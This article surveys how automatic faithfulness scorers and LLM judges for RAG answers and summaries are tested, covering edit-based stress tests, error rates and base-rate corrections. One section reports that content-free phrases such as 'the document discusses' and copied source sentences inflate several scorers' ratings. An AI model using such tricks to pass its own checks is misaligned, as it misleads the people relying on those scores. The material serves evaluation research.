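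Shared wording also affects the score when the method compares answers. For "The museum now closes at 5 p.m.", one question might be "When does the museum now close?" The source gives "7 p.m.", which shares one of its two words with "5 p.m.", so the wrong time gets an F1 of 0.5. The paraphrase "seven in the evening" shares no words with "7 p.m." and gets 0. Scialom and colleagues point out the same problem with "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics". Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* that the QuestEval implementation they tested averages three measures: word overlap, BERTScore and an estimate of whether the source answers the question. This should help with paraphrases, but it can also raise the score of a wrong answer.

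A false claim can also affect the questions. The other candidate in the museum answer is "the museum", and a model might write "What now closes at 5 p.m.?" The source doesn't answer that question, and a correct response would say so. The check would then mark "the museum" as an error, although that part of the answer is right. A less accurate question-answering model might ignore the time and reply "the museum", which scores 1 and raises the false answer's average to 0.75.

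Kamoi and colleagues call these inherited errors and found that they are the main reason such checks fail to identify which part of a summary is wrong. In one set of news summaries, QAFactEval, a newer check, generated questions from the summaries with errors, and 93% of those questions contained material copied from the summary that was missing from the source. The figure was 45% for QuestEval, which generates shorter questions. Human-written questions did not solve the problem. The checks also cover only names and noun phrases, which leaves out about 26% of the erroneous words.

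A much simpler method located errors better than the question-answering checks on all three of Kamoi and colleagues' datasets. It marks a noun, number, adjective or pronoun as correct if the same word appears anywhere in the source. This is stronger evidence that the question-answering checks are weak than that word matching is good, because word matching would mark every word of "The museum now closes at 5 p.m." as correct.

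The question-answering approach has a better record for rating whole summaries. On a large collection of expert-rated news summaries, QuestEval's precision component correlated at 0.47 with the experts' ratings of consistency with the source. ROUGE-1 correlated at 0.11 and BERTScore at 0.09, but both compared each summary with one reference summary instead of the source article, so these figures don't show how well overlap with the source would have matched the ratings. QuestEval and an earlier check called QAGS still appear in recent work, including *QFS-Composer* (2026), a summarisation system for languages with fewer resources.

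### Trained checkers

Developers have trained classifiers to check generated answers because entailment datasets were not made for that task. *MiniCheck* (2024) presents several small models that read a document and a sentence together and return a score, with 0.5 as the usual threshold. If there are several documents, the sentence passes if any of them supports it. This assumes that no claim needs evidence from two documents, although an evaluator can join the documents before checking. AlignScore, an earlier checker built on the RoBERTa language model, also returns a score that the evaluator converts into a verdict with a threshold.

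The MiniCheck team designed its training data to make matching words a poor strategy. One method splits a claim into individual facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, then turns all of the sentences into a document. It also writes versions of the document that leave out one of the sentences, and the team keeps those that no longer support the claim. In the museum example, this would mean removing "On Sundays it closes an hour earlier". The remaining text about closing times would still resemble the claim about Sundays but no longer support it. The training data therefore pairs the same claim with one document that supports it and another that doesn't. The model can't label both pairs correctly from the claim alone, and the two documents may differ only slightly in their overlap with the claim.

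A second method uses documents that people wrote. GPT-4 summarises part of a document, and the team then removes sentences from that part one at a time and checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. The two methods produced about 14,000 training examples. For its main model, the team added 21,000 difficult examples from an existing entailment dataset.

The paper gives an example of an error such a checker has to notice. In an interview about airlines that blame delays on weather and labour problems, an expert says "Weather, I understand", but rejects the labour excuse. A generated summary says that experts disagree with the airlines on both. The summary is wrong about weather, but the words "weather" and "labor" appear in both texts, and the expert does disagree with the airlines about labour.

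Vectara's HHEM, the faithfulness classifier behind the Apollo 11 example, is another trained checker. According to its model card, the first version takes the source and the claim together and returns a score from 0 to 1, where a score below 0.5 indicates a likely hallucination. Vectara trained this version on entailment data, then on three more datasets, including VitaminC and PAWS. PAWS contains sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

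The card's examples suggest that this training helped. Given "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny", the model scores "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg" close to 0, although the two sentences contain the same words. It also gives a very low score to a sentence that changes a red bridge to a blue one. With "A man walks into a bar and buys a drink" as the source, "A bloke swigs alcohol at a pub" scores 0.61. A strict scorer should arguably reject that claim, because the source doesn't say that the man drank anything or that the drink was alcoholic. The developer chose these few examples, so experiments that change an answer's wording but not its support are a better test of how much a checker depends on overlap.

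Vectara has since released newer versions of HHEM. According to Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, its public leaderboard of hallucination rates uses the commercial HHEM-2.3, while HHEM-2.1-Open can be downloaded. Results from one version may not apply to another, so anyone quoting an HHEM score should say which version produced it. These small models are appealing because they are fast and cheap. Vectara reports that the open version can check a fairly long passage in under 1.5 seconds on a desktop processor, and the MiniCheck team reports accuracy similar to GPT-4's, as of 2024, at a four-hundredth of the price.

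### LLM judges

An LLM judge reads the source and the answer, and either rates the whole response at once or, as in Ragas, checks it claim by claim. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark generator for testing judges on conversations, uses a typical claim-by-claim prompt, in which the judge must extract specific factual claims and mark each as grounded or not. Paraphrases count as grounded, and so do reasonable inferences from several statements. A judge that follows this prompt should accept "Visitors must leave by seven in the evening".

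The prompt also tells the judge not to extract claims that something is absent, unless the source directly contradicts them. The correct reply "The museum has no planetarium" would therefore usually not count towards the score, while a false claim about when the planetarium opened would count as ungrounded.

No step in this method explicitly rewards shared words, so any bias toward them must come from how the model processes the text. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) cites earlier findings that LLM judges can overlook factual errors and prefer longer responses. Such a judge might overlook one wrong detail in a claim that otherwise repeats most of a passage.

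Judges can also reject acceptable statements because the source doesn't contain them. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), an evaluation of RAG on Canadian case law, reviewed about 25 statements that a judge had marked as ungrounded. In 38% of them, the judge had penalised the answer for introducing its subject or drawing the documents together. One such statement only restated the topic of the user's question. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that labels based on agreement with a reference text often mark correct elaborations as hallucinations.

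Some systems combine a judge with direct matching to make shared mistakes less likely. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that looks for each extracted value, such as an invoice total, in the source document. An exact match gives the highest confidence, and the system also checks whether the value is next to a suitable label, such as "Total:". Exact matching would catch an invented "8 p.m." but not "5 p.m.", which appears on the museum's page. Only the label check could catch that error, and it would have to distinguish "closed at" from "now closes at". The paper illustrates the system with made-up figures, so there is no evidence yet of how well the combination works.

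### A direct comparison of similarity scores and a judge

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested several of these approaches on the same data. The main scorer weights three measures equally: the embedding similarity between the response and the closest document, the entailment score of the response's least supported sentence, and the share of the response's content words with no similar word in the documents. Sinha used several hundred hallucinated responses to set a threshold that would catch about 95% of hallucinations, then counted how many faithful responses the scorer wrongly flagged.

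| Scorer | Test data | Hallucinations caught | Faithful responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | Natural Questions, with swapped answers | 96% | 0% |
| Combined score | RAGTruth | 95% | 88% |
| Combined score | HaluEval | 95% | 100% |
| OpenAI embeddings alone | HaluEval | 95% | 100% |
| Two entailment models together | HaluEval | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | HaluEval | 67% | 7% |

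For the first row, Sinha created the hallucinations by pairing each document with the answer to a different question on a similar topic. These answers were so unlike the documents that the scorer separated them perfectly from the faithful ones. On HaluEval, the scorer flagged every faithful response and missed about 5% of the hallucinated ones, so every response it passed was hallucinated.

Sinha misleadingly describes the HaluEval errors as real hallucinations from ChatGPT. Sinha's description of the data mentions pairs of correct and hallucinated answers, and in HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers in such pairs on instruction. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, told ChatGPT to "act as a hallucination answer generator" and write something plausible but incorrect. They generated two versions of each error and had ChatGPT select the more plausible one. *CHORD* (2026),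 which uses HaluEval's question-answering items, also describes each as containing a right answer and a hallucinated one. HaluEval also includes 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses, which human annotators checked for hallucinations, but these don't come in pairs.

The 100% figure therefore shows what happens when someone deliberately makes errors resemble correct answers. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the hallucinated one is "U.S. Highway 70". This reveals a limit of similarity scores, but it doesn't predict how often they will fail on normal output. RAGTruth is better evidence for that because its errors occurred when models did ordinary tasks. However, Sinha's test set had only 65 faithful RAGTruth responses, so the 88% has a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 94%.

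Embeddings are only part of the cause of these results, although the paper's title and abstract tend to present them as the whole cause. The combined score also includes entailment and word matching, and on HaluEval each of the three measures wrongly flagged at least 98% of faithful responses when used alone. The pair of entailment models in the table wrongly flagged only 57%, so the choice of model and the way of combining scores clearly matter.

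The judge's 7% isn't directly comparable with the combined score's 100%, because the judge caught far fewer hallucinations. When Sinha lowered the combined score's target to 67%, it still wrongly flagged about 78% of faithful responses. The judge was therefore much better on this data, but this was a small study by one author, with 200 examples for the judge. An appendix also gives the judge's error rate as 11% instead of 7%. Sinha attributes the judge's advantage to reasoning, but the prompt asked GPT-4o-mini to answer only "faithful" or "hallucination", so it wrote out no reasoning. The judge also missed a third of the hallucinations, and Sinha doesn't report how many faithful responses it would reject if it had to catch 95% of hallucinations.

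## Testing a scorer by editing answers

The faithful and hallucinated responses in Sinha's test could differ in length, style and topic as well as in whether the source supported them, so it is hard to tell which of these differences each scorer picked up. Editing a single answer removes much of that uncertainty:

1. Collect answers that contain a known error, along with their sources.
2. Correct the error in each answer with as few changes as possible.
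3. Go back to the original answer and make other edits that leave its facts alone, such as a paraphrase.
4. Score every version against the same source and subtract the original answer's score.

If *s(a)* is the score of the original answer and *a′* is an edited version, the effect of the edit is

$$\Delta = s(a') - s(a)$$

A sound scorer gives a clearly positive Δ for the correction and a Δ near 0 for the harmless edits. If the museum's page lists a closing time of 7 p.m. and the answer is "The museum closes at 5 p.m.", changing the 5 to a 7 should raise the score, but changing "closes" to "shuts" should barely affect it.

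The test needs both harmless edits, which should leave the score unchanged, and edits that should change it, because a scorer that gave every answer 0.8 would pass all the harmless ones. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) compares such a scorer to a thermometer fixed at one temperature.

### Sorting answers by surface features

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, using summaries and six scorers: QuestEval, SummaC-Conv (the version of SummaC with a trained layer), AlignScore, MiniCheck, a GPT-4o-mini judge, and UniEval (a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text's quality).

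Before editing anything, they checked how well the scorers did when surface features were misleading. They trained a small neural network to predict human labels of support from features such as shared word pairs, shared names, embedding similarity, the share of new words, and how much shorter the summary was than the source. They then applied it to other summaries, calling a summary "easy" if the network was right and fairly confident, "hard" if it was wrong and fairly confident, and "medium" otherwise. A hard example might reuse almost every word of the source but swap two names.

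All six scorers were worse at separating supported from unsupported summaries in the hard group than in the easy group. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv declined sharply, while UniEval, MiniCheck and the GPT-4o-mini judge declined less. This suggests that the scorers rely partly on surface features, but labelling errors could also contribute to the decline. If an annotator mislabelled an obviously supported summary, the network would probably disagree with the label, and the summary would end up in the hard group.

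Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) used a simpler version of this test to evaluate Falsesum, a method of generating training data for entailment models. Falsesum inserts wrong facts into human-written summaries so that the true and false versions read alike. They compared a model trained partly on this data with one trained partly on FactCC, an older dataset whose false sentences were made by fixed rules such as swapping names. The test set had 1,431 summary sentences with human labels, which they sorted into five groups by overlap with the source. Their overlap measure combined the share of words that appear in the source with how continuously the summary copies it.

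The older, FactCC-trained model had a balanced accuracy of 73.9% overall. But in the group of summaries that copied heavily, with an overlap of about 0.9, it was close to 50%, which is no better than guessing, mostly because it accepted unsupported summaries. The overall score doesn't show this weakness. The Falsesum-trained model scored 83.5% overall and did better in every group, with the largest gap in that same group.

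Anyone with labelled answers can repeat this grouping without editing any answers. But the groups may differ in other ways. Heavily copied answers could contain subtler errors, for instance, and so be harder to judge even for a scorer that ignored overlap.

### Corrections compared with harmless edits

In their editing experiment, Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries that annotators had marked as inconsistent with the source and then corrected with minimal changes. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the uncorrected summaries in eight ways meant to leave the facts unchanged. These included paraphrasing, reordering sentences, replacing words with synonyms, and adding an irrelevant sentence from the source.

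QuestEval and SummaC-Conv did not score answers meaningfully higher after the errors were corrected. The other four scorers responded to corrections, but UniEval and AlignScore were overly sensitive to harmless edits. Only the GPT-4o-mini judge consistently distinguished corrections from harmless edits.

The most revealing failure was that adding a source sentence raised the scores from every scorer except QuestEval and the GPT-4o-mini judge, often by at least as much as correcting the summary did.

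Some increase would be reasonable for a scorer that reports the share of supported claims. Suppose an answer has *n* claims and one is unsupported. Correcting that claim and adding a supported one have these effects:

$$\Delta_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1}{n} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{add}} = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{1}{n(n+1)}$$

The correction should therefore raise the score *n* + 1 times as much as adding the copied sentence does. With three claims, the correction should add 0.33 and the copied sentence 0.08. If the gains are equal, the scorer is giving too much credit for the copied sentence, too little for the correction, or both.

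Rephrasing with negation also strongly affected MiniCheck and UniEval scores. One original sentence said that the author mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day. The rewrite said that the author did not realise the test was not on the day they thought. The meaning is much the same, but edits like this often lowered the score.

### Phrases with no content

Ramprasad and Wallace then looked for words that raise scores regardless of the source. For each scorer, they searched the highest-scoring fifth of summaries for unusually common word pairs. "The document" and "document discusses" were among the results, so they used "the document discusses" as one test phrase. The other was a sentence saying that the summary agrees with the document, worded slightly differently for each scorer.

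Neither phrase contains information from the source, and the first isn't a complete sentence. On their own, the phrases scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Appending them to the summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the errors did. These gains were often larger than the difference in scores between summaries from large models such as GPT-4 and much smaller ones. The GPT-4o-mini judge's scores barely changed.

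Ramprasad and Wallace also give individual examples, which they picked by hand to show large effects:

| Scorer | Claim | Claim alone | Phrase alone | Claim with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4's UK release date | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | Water has "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The MiniCheck result is almost exactly the average of 0.005 and 0.98, so its score for the claim may not have changed. In that case, the problem is that an empty phrase gets 0.98 and counts as much as a real claim. Reporting the lowest sentence score instead of the average would fix this example. AlignScore's 0.76 is higher than the average of 0.63, so averaging doesn't fully explain that increase.

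The practical effect also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the phrase would change AlignScore's verdict from reject to accept, but MiniCheck would still narrowly reject the claim about water.

### Are the edits a fair test?

One could object that appended phrases are unlike the text these scorers were built to judge, so odd scores are to be expected. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that developers present the scorers as suitable for any pair of document and summary, so it is unclear what would count as an abnormal input. Their reply is reasonable, especially for the first phrase, because its words were common in high-scoring summaries from the benchmarks. The objection is stronger for the sentence asserting agreement, which few systems would write unprompted. It hardly applies to paraphrases or copied source sentences, since ordinary answers contain both.

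A more serious problem is that "harmless" edits can change the facts. Ramprasad and Wallace checked only some of theirs. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated the harmless half of the test on human-written summaries of stories, court judgments and computer science papers, with GPT-4o making the edits. Some of their average scores for the court judgments were:

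| Scorer | Original | Paraphrased | Source sentence added | Rephrased with negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Adding a source sentence raised the average score in 16 of the 18 combinations of six scorers and three datasets. This supports the earlier finding, although many of the increases were small. In the paraphrase tests, AlignScore and SummaC-Conv made the opposite error and penalised summaries of court judgments for using different words.

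The negation column is much harder to interpret. Mujahid and colleagues used an entailment model to compare the edited summaries with the originals. It marked 54–68% of the sentences in the negated summaries as contradictions, compared with at most about 5% for any other edit. They argue that a high rate is expected, because GPT-4o could spread a negation across several clauses and preserve the meaning of the whole summary. The entailment model may also handle negation badly. But one of their own examples changes a statement that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics into one that they "do not learn" from them, which a scorer should mark down. Some of the large drops for MiniCheck and UniEval may therefore be correct, so the evidence that they mishandle negation is weaker than the averages suggest.

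Automated edits can also fail to make any relevant change. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) corrupts retrieved passages with simple rules and records whether each edit was applied, because a rule for changing numbers has no effect on a passage that contains no numbers. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) had an AI agent design and write edits to test judges of faithfulness and four other qualities. Even when the type of edit was suitable, about 29% of the generated texts failed an automatic check for the requested change. An evaluator who skipped this check would blame the judge for many of these failed edits.

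### Edit tests of LLM judges

The GPT-4o-mini judge was the best of Ramprasad and Wallace's six scorers, but newer tests show that LLM judges still miss some factual changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that judges are much better at ignoring harmless edits than at detecting edits that should change the verdict.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are recent but no longer the newest models. For each of 275 questions, a model changed one fact throughout the retrieved passages. In one case, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became 35%. The three models then wrote answers from the altered passages, and each judged all the answers against the original passages. Answers written this way have more natural wording than finished answers that are edited afterward, but they can contain errors besides the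 changed fact.

An automatic validation step checked that each change would affect the answer, that the passages remained consistent with one another, and that no trace of the original fact was left. The judges flagged 84.6% of the answers that simply repeated the false fact, but only 66.7% of those that gave both the true and the false value, perhaps because part of the answer matched the source. They flagged none of the 14 answers that gave the original value despite the altered passages.

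A scorer should also react more strongly to several errors than to one. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a language model add errors to 100 correct answers in four stages. In one example, the first error is a wrong date for the Declaration of Independence, and the last version describes the colonies as escaping Spanish rule. The scorers compared each version with the correct answer instead of a source.

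An ideal scorer's scores would have a correlation of −1 with the stage number. Six open models used as judges had correlations between −0.62 and −0.74, while Ragas' factual correctness metric, which splits the texts into claims, reached −0.87 with GPT-4o-mini. The choice of model may explain part of that gap, but Llama 3.3 70B also did better when it only split the texts into claims for an entailment model to compare (−0.83) than when it acted as the judge (−0.74). This is further evidence that checking individual claims helps, although the experiments date from 2025 and included none of the strongest judges. Gharsallah and colleagues did not test harmless edits, which they say a full evaluation also needs.

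Edit tests can also be too easy to distinguish good judges from bad ones. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) presents an open-source toolkit with a fixed set of edits, including rewrites that should reverse the verdict and paraphrases that should not. Ludwick and Hsiao ran edits from this toolkit and from SANE on 11 judge models. They compared each model's pass rate with how well it separated supported from unsupported summaries in FaithBench, a benchmark with human labels. SANE's edits ranked the judges in nearly the same order as FaithBench (rank correlation 0.85). The correlation for the toolkit's edits was only 0.10, and judges of quite different quality had similarly high pass rates on them.

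The 0.10 is imprecise because that comparison involved only 11 models and 55 test cases from the fixed set. Still, a high pass rate is more informative if other scorers fail the same edits.

### Five edits to run on any scorer

Suppose the museum's page says: "Mary Lund founded the museum, and Carl Berg designed the building. The museum closed at 5 p.m. until 2023 and now closes at 7 p.m. Dogs are not allowed in the galleries." These edits cover the main failures:

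| Edit | Before | After | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | "The museum now closes at 7 p.m." | "The museum now closes at 5 p.m." | Falls sharply |
| Swapped name | "Mary Lund founded the museum." | "Carl Berg founded the museum." | Falls sharply |
| Dropped negation | "Dogs are not allowed in the galleries." | "Dogs are allowed in the galleries." | Falls sharply |
| Appended source sentence | "The museum now closes at 5 p.m." | The same, plus "Dogs are not allowed in the galleries." | Rises to 0.5 if the score is a share of claims, and still fails if one error fails the answer |
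| True paraphrase | "The museum now closes at 7 p.m." | "Visitors must now leave by seven in the evening." | Stays about the same |

For the number and the name, it helps to also test a detail that the page doesn't contain, such as 8 p.m. or "Anna Holt". A scorer that rejects 8 p.m. but accepts 5 p.m., which is on the page, is probably just matching words. If it accepts both, it may be measuring only whether the answer and the page are about the same topic.

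If dropping the negation barely changes the score, the scorer probably gives too much weight to words such as "dogs" and "galleries". The scorer could also make the reverse error and give a low score to a supported answer because it lacks the word "not", so the evaluator should also try "Dogs must stay outside the galleries", which the page supports.

If appending a copied sentence raises the score too much, the scores for individual sentences will show whether the false claim itself now scores higher or the copied sentence only raised the average. If paraphrasing an answer lowers its score a lot, the scorer will give higher scores to systems that copy the source than to those that explain it in their own words.

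The first three edits and the paraphrase need an original answer with a high score, because a score near 0 can barely fall. In Mujahid and colleagues' results for computer science papers, AlignScore gave the original summaries an average of 0.21 and the negated ones 0.20. Since the originals already scored low, the small difference is little evidence of how AlignScore handles negation. Averages can also hide increases and decreases that cancel out, so it is better to record the change for each answer and whether the score crossed the threshold.

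A verdict that doesn't change can also be wrong both times. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) shows how often this can happen when a judge compares two answers in both orders. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict 80.9% of the time but was right both times in 61.0% of cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 96.9% and 95.3%.

If a judge's score doesn't move after a factual change, the judge may not have detected the edit. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) makes this point about judges that process images, and recommends testing separately whether they can detect the changed detail. Suppose an edit to a long text answer changes a closing time from 7 p.m., as given on the source page, to 5 p.m. An evaluator could ask the judge which time appears in the answer and which appears on the page. If it reports both correctly but still accepts the answer, the problem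 is in how it compares them. If it gets either time wrong, shorter passages or claim-by-claim checking may help.

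## Measuring how often a scorer accepts unsupported claims

Edit tests show which changes a scorer detects, but the evaluator chooses the edits, and a real system makes its own mix of mistakes. To measure how many of those mistakes a scorer accepts, people have to check a sample of real answers against their sources, label each one as supported or unsupported (whether or not the source is true), and compare the labels with the scorer's decisions.

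### From human labels to error rates

The comparison produces four counts, which together form a confusion matrix:

| | Scorer accepts | Scorer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **People say supported** | Correct acceptances (CA) | False rejections (FR) |
| **People say unsupported** | False acceptances (FA) | Correct rejections (CR) |

Each row gives one error rate:

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{FA}{FA + CR} \qquad \text{false rejection rate} = \frac{FR}{CA + FR}$$

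Balanced accuracy is the average of the scorer's accuracy on the two rows. Many papers, including *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, treat a hallucination as the positive result. In these papers, a "false negative" is a false acceptance, and "recall" is the share of unsupported items that the scorer catches.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the labels, is misleading when most claims are supported. If 95 of 100 claims are supported, a scorer that accepts everything is 95% accurate, but its false acceptance rate is 100% and its balanced accuracy is 50%.

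*EJAI* (2026) describes a tool where AI personas debate the environmental effects of data centres using retrieved evidence. Two researchers each labelled the same 185 claims, and 35 of the 370 labels were "unsupported". A scorer that accepted every claim would have agreed with 90.5% of the labels, more than GPT-4o (90.0%) or the much newer GPT-6 Astra (85.1%). GPT-4o's higher agreement therefore doesn't show that it is the better judge of the two.

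The published totals are enough to work out the error rates. GPT-4o flagged 7 claims, which were compared with 14 labels, and it disagreed with 37 labels across all the claims. It must therefore have matched 6 of the 35 "unsupported" labels. The same calculation shows that GPT-6 Astra matched 15.

| Judge | Agreement | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
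| Accept everything | 90.5% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 83% | 2% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.1% | 57% | 10% | 66% |

GPT-6 Astra's 57% is still a poor result, but inconsistent labels partly explain it. The two researchers in each pair agreed on 88.6% of claims, which implies that when one flagged a claim, the other flagged it only 40% of the time. Under the paper's rule, a judge is trustworthy if it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. GPT-4o passes that test, but the scorer that accepts every claim would pass it too.

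### FaithBench and FaithJudge

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, October 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure these errors on difficult material. The researchers ran five automatic detectors on summaries by ten language models and kept the passages where the detectors disagreed most, reasoning that obvious errors are not worth an annotator's time. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists, then marked the errors in the final set of 660 summaries.

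None of the twelve scorers tested did much better than guessing. Balanced accuracy ranged from 44.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 57.7% for GPT-4 Turbo. These figures are a poor guide to performance on ordinary summaries, because the test passages were chosen for disagreement between detectors. Whenever two detectors disagree, one of them is wrong, so this selection guarantees poor results for the detectors used to make it, and probably for similar ones.

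Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, put FaithBench next to three datasets that nobody had selected in this way. Several of the researchers worked at Vectara, whose HHEM classifier was one of the scorers. Some of the balanced accuracies were:

| Scorer | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
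| GPT-4o, reasoning before its verdict | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini, FACTS Grounding prompt | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o, Ragas prompt | 75.9% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 65.3% | 73.0% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 73.2% | 67.7% | 60.9% | 66.7% | 67.1% |

The 77.4% is the highest average of any existing method in the comparison, and the 68.8% is the highest score on FaithBench. GPT-4o did worse with the Ragas prompt, which checks a list of claims, than with a prompt that judges the whole summary. This conflicts with the earlier evidence that splitting answers into claims helps, though the prompts also differed in other ways.

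Tamber and colleagues then built FaithJudge, which gives the judge model worked examples. Before assessing a summary, the judge reads the other nine summaries of the same article, with the errors that annotators marked in them. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0%:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent with the article** | 176 | 27 |
| **Hallucinated** | 74 | 322 |

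FaithJudge therefore accepted 74 of 396 hallucinated summaries (18.7%) and rejected 27 of 203 consistent ones (13.3%).

The 18.7% rate excludes summaries that FaithBench's annotators labeled "benign" because they add information that is not in the article but that a reader would accept as true or obvious. FaithJudge accepted 50 of these 84 summaries. Under a strict definition of support, those 50 are also false acceptances, and counting them raises the rate to 25.8%.

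The method also needs people to annotate several answers to the same source before it can judge a new one, so it can't be used on live traffic, but it is practical for comparing models on a fixed set of articles. The ten models in FaithBench form 45 pairs. Tamber and colleagues report that Vectara's HHEM leaderboard ranked 16 of those pairs in the opposite order from the human labels, while FaithJudge did so for six.

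### How many accepted answers are unsupported

A false acceptance rate of 18.7% does not mean that 18.7% of accepted answers are unsupported. That share also depends on how many answers were unsupported to begin with, which is called the base rate. With π as the base rate:

$$\text{unsupported share of accepted answers} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{FAR}}{\pi \cdot \text{FAR} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{FRR})}$$

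FAR and FRR are the false acceptance and false rejection rates. With FaithJudge's rates and 1,000 summaries:

| | 10% unsupported | 40% unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported summaries accepted | 19 of 100 | 75 of 400 |
| Supported summaries accepted | 780 of 900 | 520 of 600 |
| Unsupported share of accepted summaries | 2.3% | 12.6% |
| Supported share of rejected summaries | 60% | 20% |

The scorer is equally good in both columns. The 2.3% is low mainly because 90% of the summaries were supported to begin with. If the retriever gets worse, or users start asking harder questions, the share of accepted answers that are unsupported can rise fivefold without any change in the scorer.

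The last row matters to whoever reviews the rejections. When 10% of summaries are unsupported, about 120 of the 201 rejected ones are supported, and a reviewer who keeps seeing such errors may start to approve rejected summaries without checking them carefully. In one hand-checked sample of 25 claims that a judge had flagged in *CanLegalRAGBench*, a similar share, around 60%, were grounded statements that combined material from the documents in wording far from the original.

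A scorer's rejection rate is also a poor estimate of how many answers are unsupported. FaithJudge would reject 20.1% of the summaries in the first column, twice the true share, and would reject 13.3% even if every summary were supported. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for this, where *r* is the share of answers rejected:

$$\pi = \frac{r - \text{FRR}}{1 - \text{FAR} - \text{FRR}}$$

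For *r* = 20.1%, this gives back the true 10%. The correction works only if the error rates apply to the answers being scored. FaithJudge's rates come from unusually difficult articles and a judge given worked examples, so they are used here as an illustration. To get the real figure for its own system, a team needs labels on that system's answers.

### Tests with newer judges

GPT-4o and o3-mini are old models, and newer ones do better on some tests. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) is a benchmark of legal citation checking in which AI agents look up court opinions and compare them with a text's claims about them. It reports that GPT-5 found over 80% of the misquotes and misrepresented opinions, while weaker models found around half.

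How often a scorer accepts unsupported claims depends heavily on the kind of error. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. A language model wrote supported claims from the decisions, then turned them into false ones. Some false claims contradicted the decision, for example by changing "affirmed" to "reversed". Others added something the decision doesn't mention, such as a precedent the court never cited. The tested models read the full decision with each claim.

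The best models were 97% accurate. Across the tests, the models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted, but 15.4% of those it didn't mention. The dataset has twice as many contradicted claims as unmentioned ones, so the combined false acceptance rate was about 8%. Unmentioned claims may be more common than contradicted ones among real errors. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found about four fabricated sentences for every contradiction in the summaries it examined. With that mix, the same models would accept about 13% of the unsupported claims.

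*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judges with two human annotators. One annotator marked 46 of 101 sampled claims as unsupported. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of them, GPT-5.2 missed one and Grok 4.1 Fast missed seven. All three agreed less often with the other annotator, and Grok missed 14 of the claims that annotator marked as unsupported.

These are good results, but the sampling makes it hard to find unsupported claims that Gemini accepted. The sample contained roughly equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so only about half of it could include such errors. Suppose that in normal use Gemini accepts 900 of every 1,000 claims, and 18 of those are unsupported, while 90 of the 100 it rejects are unsupported. It would then miss 18 of the 108 unsupported claims, or 17%. A sample of 50 accepted claims would contain only one unsupported claim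 on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. An evaluator who samples by verdict should therefore label more of the accepted claims and weight the results by how often the scorer gives each verdict.

Test sets can also mislead when their errors were written on request. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to find hallucinations and tested it on HaluEval, the dataset on which Sinha's similarity scorer rejected every faithful answer. The classifier reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, where ChatGPT had been told to produce the errors, but only 66–69% on two datasets of errors that models made without being told to. It presumably learned to recognize features of text that a model writes when told to hallucinate, and these don't help it find ordinary mistakes.

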